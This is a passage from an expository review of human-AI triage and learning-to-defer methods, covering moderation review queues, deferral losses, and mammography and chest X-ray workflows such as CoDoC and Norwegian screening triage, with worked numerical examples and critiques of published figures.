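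### Dividing a fixed amount of human effort

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, add that a case given to the algorithm frees human time for the others. Suppose that a hospital has a set of images and a budget of B readings. It chooses a set S of images for the algorithm alone and divides the readings among the remaining set T. If g(x) is the algorithm's expected error on image x, and f(x, k) is the human error after k readings, the hospital should minimise

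sum of g(x) over S + sum of f(x, k) over T,

without using more than B readings in total. Replacing the doctors completely and not using the algorithm at all are the two extreme solutions.

An exact solution would require knowing how much each extra reading helps on each image. Raghu and colleagues simplify the problem by giving every image in T the same number of readings. If there are 1,000 images and 1,000 readings, and the algorithm handles 600 images, the other 400 get an average of 2.5 readings each. The hospital then ranks the images by human error minus algorithm error and gives the algorithm those with the largest difference.

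This ranking can lead to the opposite decision from Chow's rule. If the algorithm has a 20% chance of being wrong about an image and the doctors have a 30% chance, the algorithm should decide, even though its prediction is uncertain. If the chances are 5% and 1%, the image should go to the doctors.

Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage caused by diabetes. The task was to decide which patients needed a specialist, and the correct answer was the one several doctors reached after discussing the image. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. The researchers' "optimal triage" reduced the error to about 3.5%. The algorithm was more often the better of the two, but the doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the images.

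In practice, the hospital has to predict when the doctors or the algorithm will be wrong. The researchers trained two small networks to do this, one for the doctors' errors and one for the algorithm's. Triage based on these predictions beat either the doctors or the algorithm alone. Triage based on the true error rates, which no hospital would know in advance, did much better, so more accurate predictions of error could improve triage a lot. Part of the gain from triage came from combining several doctors' opinions on the images left to them.

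Ranking images by the algorithm's own uncertainty identified a group, 35% of the total, on which it made no errors. Ranking by the predicted difference identified an error-free 44%. Even a hospital that considers an algorithm's error far worse than a doctor's could automate such a group. But the researchers found where the errors began by looking at the results, so a hospital would need to set the cut-off in advance and test it on new images. Even zero errors in 800 new images would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4%.

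These percentages come from a 2019 network and are weak evidence about current models. The method still applies to a better algorithm, although the share of images worth giving to doctors may be much smaller.

### Training a model to defer

So far, the model has been trained for accuracy first, and the choice of cases to hand over has come afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train for the accuracy of the whole system instead, which they call learning to defer. Their training data include both the correct answer to each case and the reviewer's answer. The loss on a case, which training tries to make small, is

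(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the reviewer's loss,

where s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. Engineers can add a fixed charge for each deferral. Training adjusts the model's predictions and the choice of s together, but it has no control over the reviewer.

Madras and colleagues prove that the reject option is the special case in which the reviewer's loss is the same for every patient or comment. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. The reject option would pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide.

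A model trained this way can be less accurate on its own but make the combined system more accurate. Suppose that 60% of a site's comments are in a slang that its moderators understand perfectly. One simple model classifies 80% of the slang comments and 80% of the others correctly. A second classifies only 60% of the slang comments correctly but 98% of the others, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Training for accuracy alone would favour the first model. But if moderators handle all the slang, the system is right 92% of the time with the first model and 99% with the second. The loss above favours the second because it ignores the model's errors on deferred comments.

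Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, expect the gains to be largest when the model or its training data are limited. In one of their experiments, a simulated expert knew five of ten kinds of image. With only 2,000 training images, their method was right 70% of the time, compared with 62% for a method that trained separate models of the task and the expert. A large model with plenty of data may learn both the slang and the other comments, in which case specialising would help less. Deferring would still help when the moderator has information the model lacks.

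### What a consistent loss guarantees

Training improves a model through many small adjustments. A small adjustment usually changes no decisions, so training can't easily minimise the number of errors directly. Engineers instead minimise a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. But the model with the lowest surrogate loss may not be the one with the fewest errors. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it perfectly, with unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the model, would also give the best possible decisions.

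Mozannar and Sontag first work out what those decisions are when only the number of errors matters. The system should defer if the reviewer's chance of being right about a case is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. They then treat "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. If q is the weight that the model puts on each answer, with all the weights adding up to 1, their loss on a case is

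−log q(correct answer) − log q(defer),

where the second term counts only if the reviewer got the case right.

This loss is provably consistent. Suppose that a comment has a 70% chance of being toxic and that the moderator has a 90% chance of judging it correctly. The weights that minimize the loss are then 0.7/1.9 ≈ 0.37 for "toxic", 0.3/1.9 ≈ 0.16 for "harmless" and 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47 for "defer". "Defer" correctly gets the largest weight, because the moderator is more likely to be right (90%) than a prediction of "toxic" (70%).

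The guarantee is weaker for models of restricted form, as simulations from the same work show. In 200 artificial problems with simple linear models, the consistent loss did no better than training two separate models and comparing their confidence. A variant that trained the classifier only on cases the reviewer got wrong was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the two-model method. It would help to have a different guarantee, that training will find an error-free combination of classifier and deferral rule if the allowed models include one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the early losses, including those for several experts, lack this property.

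Consistency also doesn't guarantee fairness. Mozannar and Sontag simulated the moderation of 24,783 tweets, using a separate language model to identify those in African-American English. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in this dialect more often than other harmless tweets, with a gap of 23 percentage points. The simulated reviewer's gap was only 3 points. When the system deferred to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 45 points, and learned deferral did not reduce it much. A system can therefore be less fair than either of its parts, so a platform has to test the whole workflow.

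### New reviewers, missing labels and full queues

Hospitals and platforms rarely have a reviewer's answer for every training case. To fill the gaps, Mozannar and Sontag train a second model on the cases the reviewer did label and use it to predict where the reviewer would be wrong on the rest. They tested this on small photographs labeled by ordinary people, who were right about 95.2% of the time. Their system reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the method that compares confidence. But it sent 48% of the photographs to people, more than twice the other method's 21%.

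Staff also change, so a model may have to work with reviewers it has never encountered. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes one model that can adapt to a new reviewer. It summarises a few of her past decisions, only 20 labelled images in the hardest test, and predicts which new images she will get right. During training, these predictions replace the missing labels. The model performed almost as well as a system trained with every label. However, the reviewers were simulated, and were always right about some kinds of image and always wrong about others. A radiologist's mistakes are less predictable, so the model would learn much less about her from 20 examples.

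*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses real labels from many people, most of whom saw only part of the data. It groups people who make similar mistakes and trains a model for each group. A new user labels a small test set, and the system assigns her to the group she most resembles. That group's model then combines her answer with its own. If she does better on the test set than the basic model, the system does not pair her with a model, which would exclude some of the experts a hospital most wants to involve.

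With several reviewers, the system can treat each one as a separate option and choose whichever has the lowest expected loss. This rule could send nearly every difficult scan to the best radiologist. A hospital can prevent this by adding a penalty for using each reviewer's time and raising the radiologist's penalty until her queue is short enough. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, build limits on clinicians' workload into the system. One network weighs the clinician's answer against those of several models, each trained for a different group of patients, and another network combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy, fairness and human work than methods that address fairness or cooperation separately. The system needs to know a patient's group only during training.

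### When two judgments are better than one

The usual standard for a combination of person and model is complementarity. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it for a given task and set of cases as

L(team) < min{L(person), L(model)},

where L is the average loss, such as the share of wrong answers. The team has to beat the better of the two, so it is not enough for a model to improve a radiologist who still does worse than the model alone.

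Suppose that a model is right about 92 of 100 scans and a radiologist about 90.

| | Radiologist right | Radiologist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 85 | 7 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 3 |

Deferring any of the 5 scans that only the radiologist gets right removes an error, while deferring any of the 7 that only the model gets right adds one. A perfect deferral rule would get 97 scans right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) calls the 5 scans the opportunity. Without such scans, no deferral rule could beat the model.

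There is less to gain from handing over cases when the model and the radiologist make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about 0.8 scans in 100 instead of 3, and the radiologist could correct 7.2 of the model's errors instead of 5. A less accurate radiologist whose mistakes differ from the model's can therefore be more useful than a more accurate one who makes the same mistakes as the model.

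Handing over the right scans could help a lot, but only if someone can tell which scans those are, and good calibration is not enough for that. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for combining two predictors' calibrated probabilities into one decision will sometimes do worse than the less accurate predictor, unless it essentially always follows the same one. In the following example, a moderator and a model are both perfectly calibrated on 340 comments.

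| Comments | Moderator's probability of toxicity | Model's probability of toxicity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | toxic |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.10 | toxic |
| 270 | 0.10 | 0.10 | harmless |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | harmless |

Each of them alone is wrong about 40 comments. Following whoever is more confident gives 70 errors, because the more confident one is wrong whenever they disagree. Averaging their probabilities also gives 70. But a site with records of both judgments and the correct labels would find that all the disputed comments are toxic, and removing them would leave only 10 errors.

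Learning to defer uses this kind of record. Without one, under the theorem, one party can safely overrule the other only if it is certain, not just very confident. The surgical scar that fully explains a suspicious distortion comes close to such a case.

According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), a person and a model who are each 80% accurate can gain from combining their confidence only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. This limit falls as accuracy rises, and is close to zero for a nearly perfect pair. The exact figures depend on a particular statistical model of how the two reach their judgments, but the trend makes sense because two very accurate judges leave few errors to correct.

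*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers what happens as a model improves. People who ignore the overlap between their own information and the model's count the same evidence twice. A weak model can then make their decisions worse, and a very strong one does better without them. The person and the model can outperform either alone (complementarity) only if the model becomes good enough to help before it becomes good enough to replace the person. More overlap narrows the range of model accuracy where this is possible, and enough overlap eliminates it.

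Some evidence suggests that these limits matter in practice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical case studies and found that people correct a model less when it is much more accurate than they are, a pattern it calls the dominance trap. People and models could still complement each other despite some automation bias if their errors were different enough. In forecasting tests, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that current models do not naturally meet the conditions on error correlation, and that prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect.

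Complementarity is also an incomplete goal. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two poor judges can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, and that the definition doesn't account for the size of the gain or the time it took. Results can also be worse for some groups even when complementarity is achieved overall. A workflow can be worth adopting without achieving it. If a screening programme found as many cancers as before with the same number of false alarms but half as many readings, it would save a lot of work without being more accurate than its radiologists.

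## Simulations on stored comments and scans

The theory of deferral treats as known some facts that a hospital or platform has to estimate, such as how often its reviewers are wrong about a given kind of case. In a simulation, the model scores stored comments or scans, a rule picks some of them for review, and the researchers fill in the human decision, either by assuming it is correct or by looking up what a person decided at the time. This choice greatly affects the results.

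### Two ways to fill a moderator's queue

Kivlichan and colleagues compared two review scores, which a site uses to rank comments for human review. The toxicity score is p, the model's probability that a comment is toxic, so moderators start with the comments the model rates most likely to be toxic. The uncertainty score is p(1 − p), which puts comments with p closest to 0.5 first.

Suppose a moderator has time to read only one of three comments, for which p is 0.97, 0.55 and 0.10. Ranking by toxicity score puts the first comment at the top, while ranking by uncertainty puts the second at the top, because the uncertainty scores are about 0.03, 0.25 and 0.09. If the probabilities are accurate, the model has a 3% chance of being wrong about the first comment and a 45% chance of being wrong about the second, so reading the second is much more likely to correct a mistake.

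The models were versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, trained on Wikipedia discussions. The simulated moderator read between 0.1% and 20% of the comments, on both Wikipedia and the news site, and always judged them correctly.

### What each review adds

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed comments on which the model would have been wrong. If the moderator is always right, a comment gets the correct label in two situations: the model was right about it, or the model was wrong and the moderator read it. The first share is the model's accuracy. The second is the review capacity α, the share of comments that moderators have time to read, multiplied by the review efficiency. This gives

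collaborative accuracy = model accuracy + α × review efficiency.

Suppose a model classifies 96% of 100,000 comments correctly, which leaves 4,000 errors. Moderators can read 5% of the comments, or 5,000. If the review efficiency is 40%, they correct 2,000 errors and the accuracy rises to 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 98%. Picking the 5,000 comments at random would give a review efficiency of only 4% and an accuracy of 96.2%.

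The maximum possible review efficiency falls as review capacity grows. If the model makes 4,000 errors, efficiency cannot exceed 80% when moderators read 5,000 comments, or 20% when they read 20,000. Even with a perfect ranking, a platform that hires more moderators should therefore expect each of them to correct fewer mistakes.

### Changing the queue or changing the model

On the Wikipedia comments, using the uncertainty score instead of the toxicity score to choose what to review helped more than any change to the model. Kivlichan and colleagues mainly used two measures that do not depend on a particular threshold. AUROC is the chance that the system scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. AUPRC summarises the share of flagged comments that are toxic as the threshold changes, so it is more sensitive to false flags when toxicity is rare. Switching to the uncertainty score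 added about 0.01 to the combined system's AUROC and 0.05 to its AUPRC, and raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points.

By comparison, the ten versions of the model had almost the same AUROC on Wikipedia before any review, from 0.973 to 0.974. One version averaged ten separately trained copies of BERT, so a site that used it would have to train and run ten models for very little gain in AUROC.

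The advantage of the uncertainty score was less clear on the news sites. Some of the models there were trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy cases, and this by itself brought a large improvement. With focal loss, the choice of review score made only a small difference to AUPRC.

The toxicity score can also have a higher review efficiency than the uncertainty score once moderators read enough comments. This happened at a capacity of roughly 10% to 15% on Wikipedia but at only about 2% on the news sites. It happened because the models made many false flags, and a moderator who works down from the highest toxicity scores eventually reads all of them. Plain BERT was wrong about 3.7% of the news comments, but only 2.5% of the comments were toxic, so at least 1.2% of all comments were false flags. The models trained with focal loss made fewer errors, and for them the toxicity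 score never overtook the uncertainty score on the news sites.

Even past this point, the combined AUROC stayed higher with the uncertainty score. Reviewers who see only high-scoring comments can correct false flags, but they can't find toxic comments that the model rated harmless.

Both AUROC and the accuracy formula treat the two kinds of error equally. If a site considers a missed threat 20 times as bad as a wrongly removed joke, a review band based on that weighting sits at much lower values of p, and neither review score ranks those comments first.

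### How well uncertainty survives a change of website

Plain BERT's AUROC fell from 0.97 on Wikipedia to 0.78 on the news sites, a drop of 0.19, although the paper's text gives the drop as about 0.28. Its AUPRC fell from 0.80 to 0.67.

The model's uncertainty still predicted its errors well. A randomly chosen error had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction 92% of the time on Wikipedia and 94% of the time on the news sites. The news-site figure may be high partly because most news comments were harmless and easy to classify. Even so, the result suggests that a model's uncertainty can remain useful for choosing which comments to review even when the model is much less accurate on new material.

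Common measures of calibration did not predict which models would work best with a moderator, because a model can give poor probabilities but still rank the comments well. The model with the best review efficiency was not always part of the best system, because the system's performance also depended on the model's accuracy on the comments the moderator did not review.

Confident mistakes remain a danger. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a model may rely on superficial cues, such as a slur that a group has reclaimed, and label a friendly comment toxic with high confidence. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, a paper from 2026, applies this to fairness and argues that deferral by confidence protects everyone only if confidence tracks correctness equally well across groups. If a model has low confidence when it misjudges most users but high confidence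 when it misjudges gay users, moderators will correct the mistakes about most users and never see those about gay users.

### When a language model states its confidence

Current language models can apply a written policy without special training. Platforms can get a confidence figure from them by reading the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer, or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested both methods on about 1,400 items from seven collections of harmful and harmless text. The models tested were mostly small and older than today's leading ones.

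All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which makes every prediction less extreme by the same factor. This reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to between a sixth and a third of its original size. But it didn't change the order of the predictions from least to most confident, so a platform that sends the least confident half to moderators would still send the same half.

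The following table shows the effect of that rule. The last two columns are calculated from Hu's results, and the final column assumes that reviewers are always right.

| Model | Wrong without review | Wrong in the half it decides | Wrong in the half people review | Errors left overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 22.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 26.2% | 4.2% |
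| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 39.0% | 6.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 39.7% | 12.4% |

Mistral and OLMo have almost the same review efficiency, but OLMo leaves twice as many errors. OLMo makes so many mistakes that even a poor ranking puts plenty of them in the review queue. Review efficiency is therefore better suited to comparing two rankings of the same model's predictions than to choosing between models, for which it is a bad measure.

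Half of Hu's items were harmful, and no platform could afford to have people read half of its comments, so these percentages won't apply to a real site. The probabilities ranked errors better than the stated numbers did for all six models, but they may be hard to get, since the provider of one newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, does not reveal them.

### Training a second model to find the mistakes

A platform can train a small second model to predict when the first is wrong, rather than relying on one confidence figure. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) do this in *LLM Performance Predictors*, using the language model's probabilities, its stated confidence and two special answers. One answer means that there is too little evidence to decide, perhaps because a video has no transcript, and the other means that the policy does not clearly cover the case. The first sends the case to a senior reviewer,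 and the second alerts the platform that it may need a clearer rule.

The researchers tested the method on about 900 decisions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had made on English text, 150 of them wrong. The best threshold on a single confidence measure sent 331 cases to people, while the second model sent 148. Judging by the published costs, each method caught about 100 of the errors, so review efficiency, the share of reviewed cases that were errors, rose from about 31% to 68%.

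The reported savings are less reliable. Bachar and colleagues find that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, compared with $127 for accepting all of the language model's answers. However, they count each caught error twice, by leaving out its cost and then also subtracting it. If they counted each one once, the second model's workflow would cost about $123. The saving is small because they price a review at 64% of the cost of an error, so reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed cases are mistakes. If reviews cost less, the same improvement in the queue would save much more.

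Results on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages were mixed. By the researchers' own measure of cost, the second model did no better than the best simple threshold for three of the nine language models. It also needs at least several hundred past decisions with correct labels, which a platform with a new policy would not have.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) applied a similar method to 898 conversations between software developers. Abuse in these conversations is often subtle, and harsh words about code can be acceptable. The language model scored each conversation on eight qualities, such as whether tension was rising and whether the participants were reaching agreement. A second model then used these scores to predict which toxicity labels were wrong.

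The second model caught 69% of the wrong labels by sending 8.9% of the conversations to people. A threshold on the language model's stated confidence caught only 14%, because the language model almost always reported high confidence. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the confidence figures came from a separate prompt. The published percentages imply that this prompt led to only about 42 wrong labels, compared with 78 for the main one. After review, about 36 wrong labels would remain with the threshold and 24 with the second model. The second model is still better, but it required people to read 80 conversations instead of 15.

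Comparing the first language model's predictions with a second model's hardly helped. The two disagreed on 87 conversations, but the first was wrong on only about four of these. A platform that uses disagreement between two models as its review score should first check that the disagreements contain more mistakes than a random sample.

### Disputed comments and costly mistakes

A model's confidence can mislead a platform that wants people to handle the most controversial comments. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, using 142,658 comments from the same news-site collection that Kivlichan and colleagues used. The collection records what share of raters called each comment toxic, so it shows where people disagree. The model's uncertainty was almost unrelated to that disagreement. For example, the model gave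 one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, but only 40% of raters called it toxic.

Six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, worked better. Raters were more likely to have disagreed when the model's predictions were uncertain on several of them. The method failed on a separate hate speech dataset, probably because the six questions didn't match what people disagreed about there.

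But review did not reduce penalties the most for the most disputed comments. Yadav set the penalty at 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review, then averaged the penalty over all review capacities.

| How the site ranks comments for review | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Best possible ranking | 0.417 |
| Closeness of the model's raw probability to 0.5 | 0.504 |
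| Expected loss, after correcting the probabilities | 0.505 |
| Uncertainty about the six narrower questions | 0.542 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Closeness of the corrected probability to 0.5 | 0.554 |

The simple uncertainty score does well in the second row only by coincidence. The model exaggerates toxicity, so a raw probability of 0.5 corresponds to about 24% of raters calling the comment toxic. With this row's error weights, a site should start removing comments at 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. The exaggeration moves the model's point of greatest uncertainty close to this threshold, where the expected loss from mistakes is highest. Once Yadav corrects the probabilities, ranking by uncertainty is slightly worse than picking comments at random. The expected-loss rule from decision theory doesn't depend on this coincidence, but it needs the corrected probabilities.

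This also limits what we can conclude from the success of p(1 − p) on Wikipedia, where it was the better of only two scores when both kinds of error counted equally. A site that wants people to judge controversial speech needs a score it has tested against human disagreement.

More capable models may not remove the problem. Yadav also gave 56 comments to 14 leading language models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini. Their AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, and only the best was clearly ahead of the cheap model at 0.83. The sample is too small to rank the models reliably. The comments were also chosen so that many of them split the raters, which makes it hard to score much higher.

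A good result for one cheap model does not always hold for another. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compared two such models, Jev and Laya, on five collections of comments. Jev's confidence was useful for choosing comments to review in several settings, while Laya's was a poorer guide to its errors.

All these simulations treat the collection's labels as the truth. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, labelled 1.25 million of the news-site comments and flagged 22.3%. It flagged 65% of the comments that the raters considered toxic and 19% of the others, so the raters agreed with only about 22% of its flags. A simulated moderator who is "always right" would reverse the rest, nearly four in five, but a real moderator following her site's policy might well agree with some of those flags.

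### Learning from recorded clinicians

Medical archives often include a clinician's decision on each scan, so researchers don't have to assume that clinicians are perfect. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, used such records to build CoDoC, a system that decides whether to accept a diagnostic model's answer or defer to a clinician. *Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in 2023.

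CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the model's score, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. It doesn't use the image or change the diagnostic model. This is a practical advantage over methods that train the diagnostic model and the deferral system together, because hospitals usually buy models that they aren't able or allowed to alter.

For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the model did better on past cases with similar scores. Suppose the archive holds 250 cancers and 10,000 healthy scans, and 10 of the cancers and 100 of the healthy scans have scores close to 0.6. The model flags all 110. The radiologists found 7 of the 10 cancers and correctly cleared 90 of the 100 healthy scans. Deferring these scans to the radiologists would lower the workflow's sensitivity by 3/250, or 1.2 percentage points, and raise its specificity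 by 90/10,000, or 0.9 points. If the hospital values a point of each equally, CoDoC should leave these cases to the model. If the hospital cares more about avoiding false alarms, so that a point of specificity counts as much as 1.5 points of sensitivity, CoDoC should defer them.

CoDoC repeats this comparison across the whole range of scores. It typically defers cases with scores in a middle band and uses the model's prediction for those on either side. An archive may contain only a few cancers near any one score, so CoDoC also smooths the counts across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large archives, but on a small American one it worked better than searching directly for the best pair of thresholds.

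### The British mammograms

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. The following results are for a version that deferred to the usual double reading.

| | Double reading alone | CoDoC with double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| Specificity | 96.1% | 96.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 48 | 41 |
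| Readings per examination | 2.1 | 0.7 |

CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading, with 66% less work for clinicians. The paper's summary reports 25% fewer false positives, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%. The model alone was less accurate than double reading, with a sensitivity of 64.9% and a specificity of 93.9%, so the combination did better than either the model or double reading alone.

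CoDoC raised sensitivity, specificity or both for every radiologist in the test, including those whose opinions were not in its training data. It worked less well for women over 70, for whom the model gave many more false alarms than the radiologists did. CoDoC deferred more of these women's scans, without being given their ages, but recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

The diagnostic model was also less accurate on images from an American centre whose data it had not trained on. After the researchers retuned CoDoC with local cases, the combination again did better than the model or the radiologists alone. A hospital could therefore adapt the deferral rule to its own patients even if it can't retrain the model. It would still need local records with confirmed outcomes, and confirmed cancers take years to accumulate.

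These results all come from old cases. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) calls the work "purely theoretical" and notes that nobody had tried CoDoC in a clinic.

### Two tuberculosis products that deferral could not improve

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people at tuberculosis centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. The X-ray is used to decide who gets Xpert, an expensive genetic test for the tuberculosis bacterium. Five companies' models had scored the images, and radiologists had read them independently.

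For three of the models, deferring some cases to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. Radiologists had to read roughly a quarter to a third of the X-rays. The other two models did not benefit.

To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped these two models, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate bands of scores and tuned it on the same cases used for the test. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the models alone. These were the two most accurate products, and the radiologists were not reliably better than them at any score.

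Ruling out bad decision rules is among the most useful things a simulation can do. A good result on old cases may not hold up in practice, but if a rule fails even when it was chosen using the correct answers, a hospital has little reason to spend money on a trial of it. The test only rules out rules based on the model's score, though, so a radiologist who knew about a patient's symptoms might still correct the model.

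### Clearing the lowest scores in Norway

A simpler use of triage is to have radiologists skip the examinations that look safest. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, simulated this with Transpara 1.7 on 13,896 examinations from one Norwegian hospital. They deliberately included far more cancers than a normal screening population has. Removing every examination with a score from 1 to 5 would have had the following effect.

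| | Total | Removed from reading | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 13,896 | 7,475 | 54% |
| Recalls that found no cancer | 568 | 219 | 38.7% |
| Cancers found at screening | 949 | 15 | 1.6% |
| Interval cancers | 305 | 74 | 24.3% |

Of the cancers in the last two rows, radiologists caught 15 at the time that the new workflow would have missed. Double reading had already missed the other 74, the interval cancers, so removing those examinations would do no additional harm in the replay. But it would remove any chance that a more attentive radiologist or a better model could find them.

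A much larger study, *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, used Norwegian data from 2004 to 2021. Treating the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores as normal would have missed 107 of the 5,977 cancers found at screening (1.8%), or about one for every 6,700 unread examinations. For 12 of the 107, both radiologists had rated suspicion at 3 or more out of 5, so at least some of these cancers were fairly visible to people.

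Whether this is a good exchange depends on how the programme uses the time it saves. If it only cuts spending, 107 women are worse off. If the radiologists use the time to read the remaining examinations more carefully, they might find more than 107 other cancers, but a replay cannot count those.

Koch and colleagues also found that whether the model or the radiologists detected more cancers depended on breast density. Among women with the densest breasts, a Transpara score of 10 identified 80.9% of the cancers, compared with 62.8% for double reading. Among those with the least dense breasts, the score identified 79.3%, compared with 93.5% for double reading. The comparison favours the model, which gave a score of 10 to 9.1% of the women without cancer, many more than a programme would recall. The densest group also included fewer than 100 cancers. Still, the results suggest that a deferral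 rule might do better if it used breast density as well as the score.

### Reviewers who are sometimes wrong

The formula for collaborative accuracy can be adapted to a moderator who makes mistakes. If she is wrong about a share e of the comments she reads, then

gain in accuracy = α × (review efficiency − e).

In the earlier example, a capacity of 5% and a review efficiency of 40% added 2 points of accuracy. If the moderator is wrong about 10% of the comments they review, the gain falls to 1.5 points. At a capacity of 20%, the review efficiency cannot exceed 20%, so a moderator with a 20% error rate would not improve accuracy even with a perfect ranking. The most uncertain comments are often hard for people too, so assuming a perfect moderator probably exaggerates the value of review most when queues are large.

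CoDoC avoids this problem by using recorded opinions. If the radiologists did badly on the same scans as the model, deferring those scans to them would show no advantage. Comment collections could support the same test if they included both each moderator's decision and a more careful judgment of the same comment.

Average accuracy can hide cases where people do better than algorithms. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares radiologists' recorded opinions on 500 chest X-rays with the predictions of eight leading algorithms. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally accurate overall, but the radiologists beat all eight on a large subset of the images. Like the algorithms, the radiologists had only the X-rays to work from, so their advantage did not come from knowing more about the patients.

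### Predicting where readers will disagree

A hospital could also look for cases where a second opinion is likely to differ from the first. For *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to interpret 50,312 chest X-rays, with at least two people reading each image. They used these readings to train a model to predict from the image alone whether two radiologists would disagree, and whether a radiologist would disagree with an AI system.

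Both predictions could serve as review scores. If a radiologist would almost certainly agree with the AI system, her reading is unlikely to change the result. If two radiologists would probably disagree, the hospital could assign both of them from the start instead of waiting for one to ask for help.

But disagreement does not show who is right. Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each interpretation with the original hospital report, which a single radiologist wrote and which may be wrong. To learn whether sending disputed images to more people improves diagnosis, researchers would need outcomes such as later scans or laboratory tests.

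### What stored cases leave out

The simulations reuse recorded decisions, so they assume that people would decide exactly as they did under the old arrangement. In the large Norwegian study, radiologists found about 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations. If they no longer read the lowest-scoring 70%, the rate among the examinations they do read would rise to about 19 per 1,000. Radiologists who expect cancer three times as often may look more closely, or may recall more healthy women.

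It also assumes that they would make the same decisions if they knew why they had been given a case. A radiologist who learns that CoDoC has deferred a scan knows that the model's score was neither very low nor very high, which might influence her even if she never sees the score.

The simulations also leave out fatigue and delay. A good review score removes the easy comments, so a real moderator reads borderline abuse for hours. The simulated moderator's accuracy never declines, and she takes no longer over difficult comments and never falls behind. On a real site, a correct decision may come too late if hundreds of people have already read the comment.

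Stored comments can't show how people would react to the workflow either. If moderators had removed an insult within a minute, the angry replies below it might never have been written, and its writer might have tried again with a different spelling. The news-site comments that Kivlichan and colleagues used test a model on one change of website, but the people who wrote them were not trying to get past that model. New slang, new X-ray machines and new diseases are missing from an archive until somebody has collected and labelled examples, so simulations can't test the workflow on them while they are still new.

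Some of the possible benefits are equally hard to measure. Koch and colleagues looked at the previous mammograms of 745 women whose cancer was later found at screening. Transpara gave 312 of these earlier mammograms (42%) its highest score, although radiologists had cleared nearly all the women at the time. In some of them, the cancer may already have been visible. Any benefit depends on whether a radiologist who saw the score would have recalled the woman or dismissed the score as another false alarm.

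## Experiments in which people receive a model's prediction

In a simulation, researchers have to assume how people would react to a model's prediction, but in an experiment they can measure it by giving people similar cases with and without the prediction. A doctor and a model achieve complementarity only if the doctor with the prediction is more accurate than both the doctor alone and the model alone. On average across published experiments, people with a model's help do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In a large experiment with radiologists, the help did not improve their average accuracy.

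### Chest X-rays with and without a prediction

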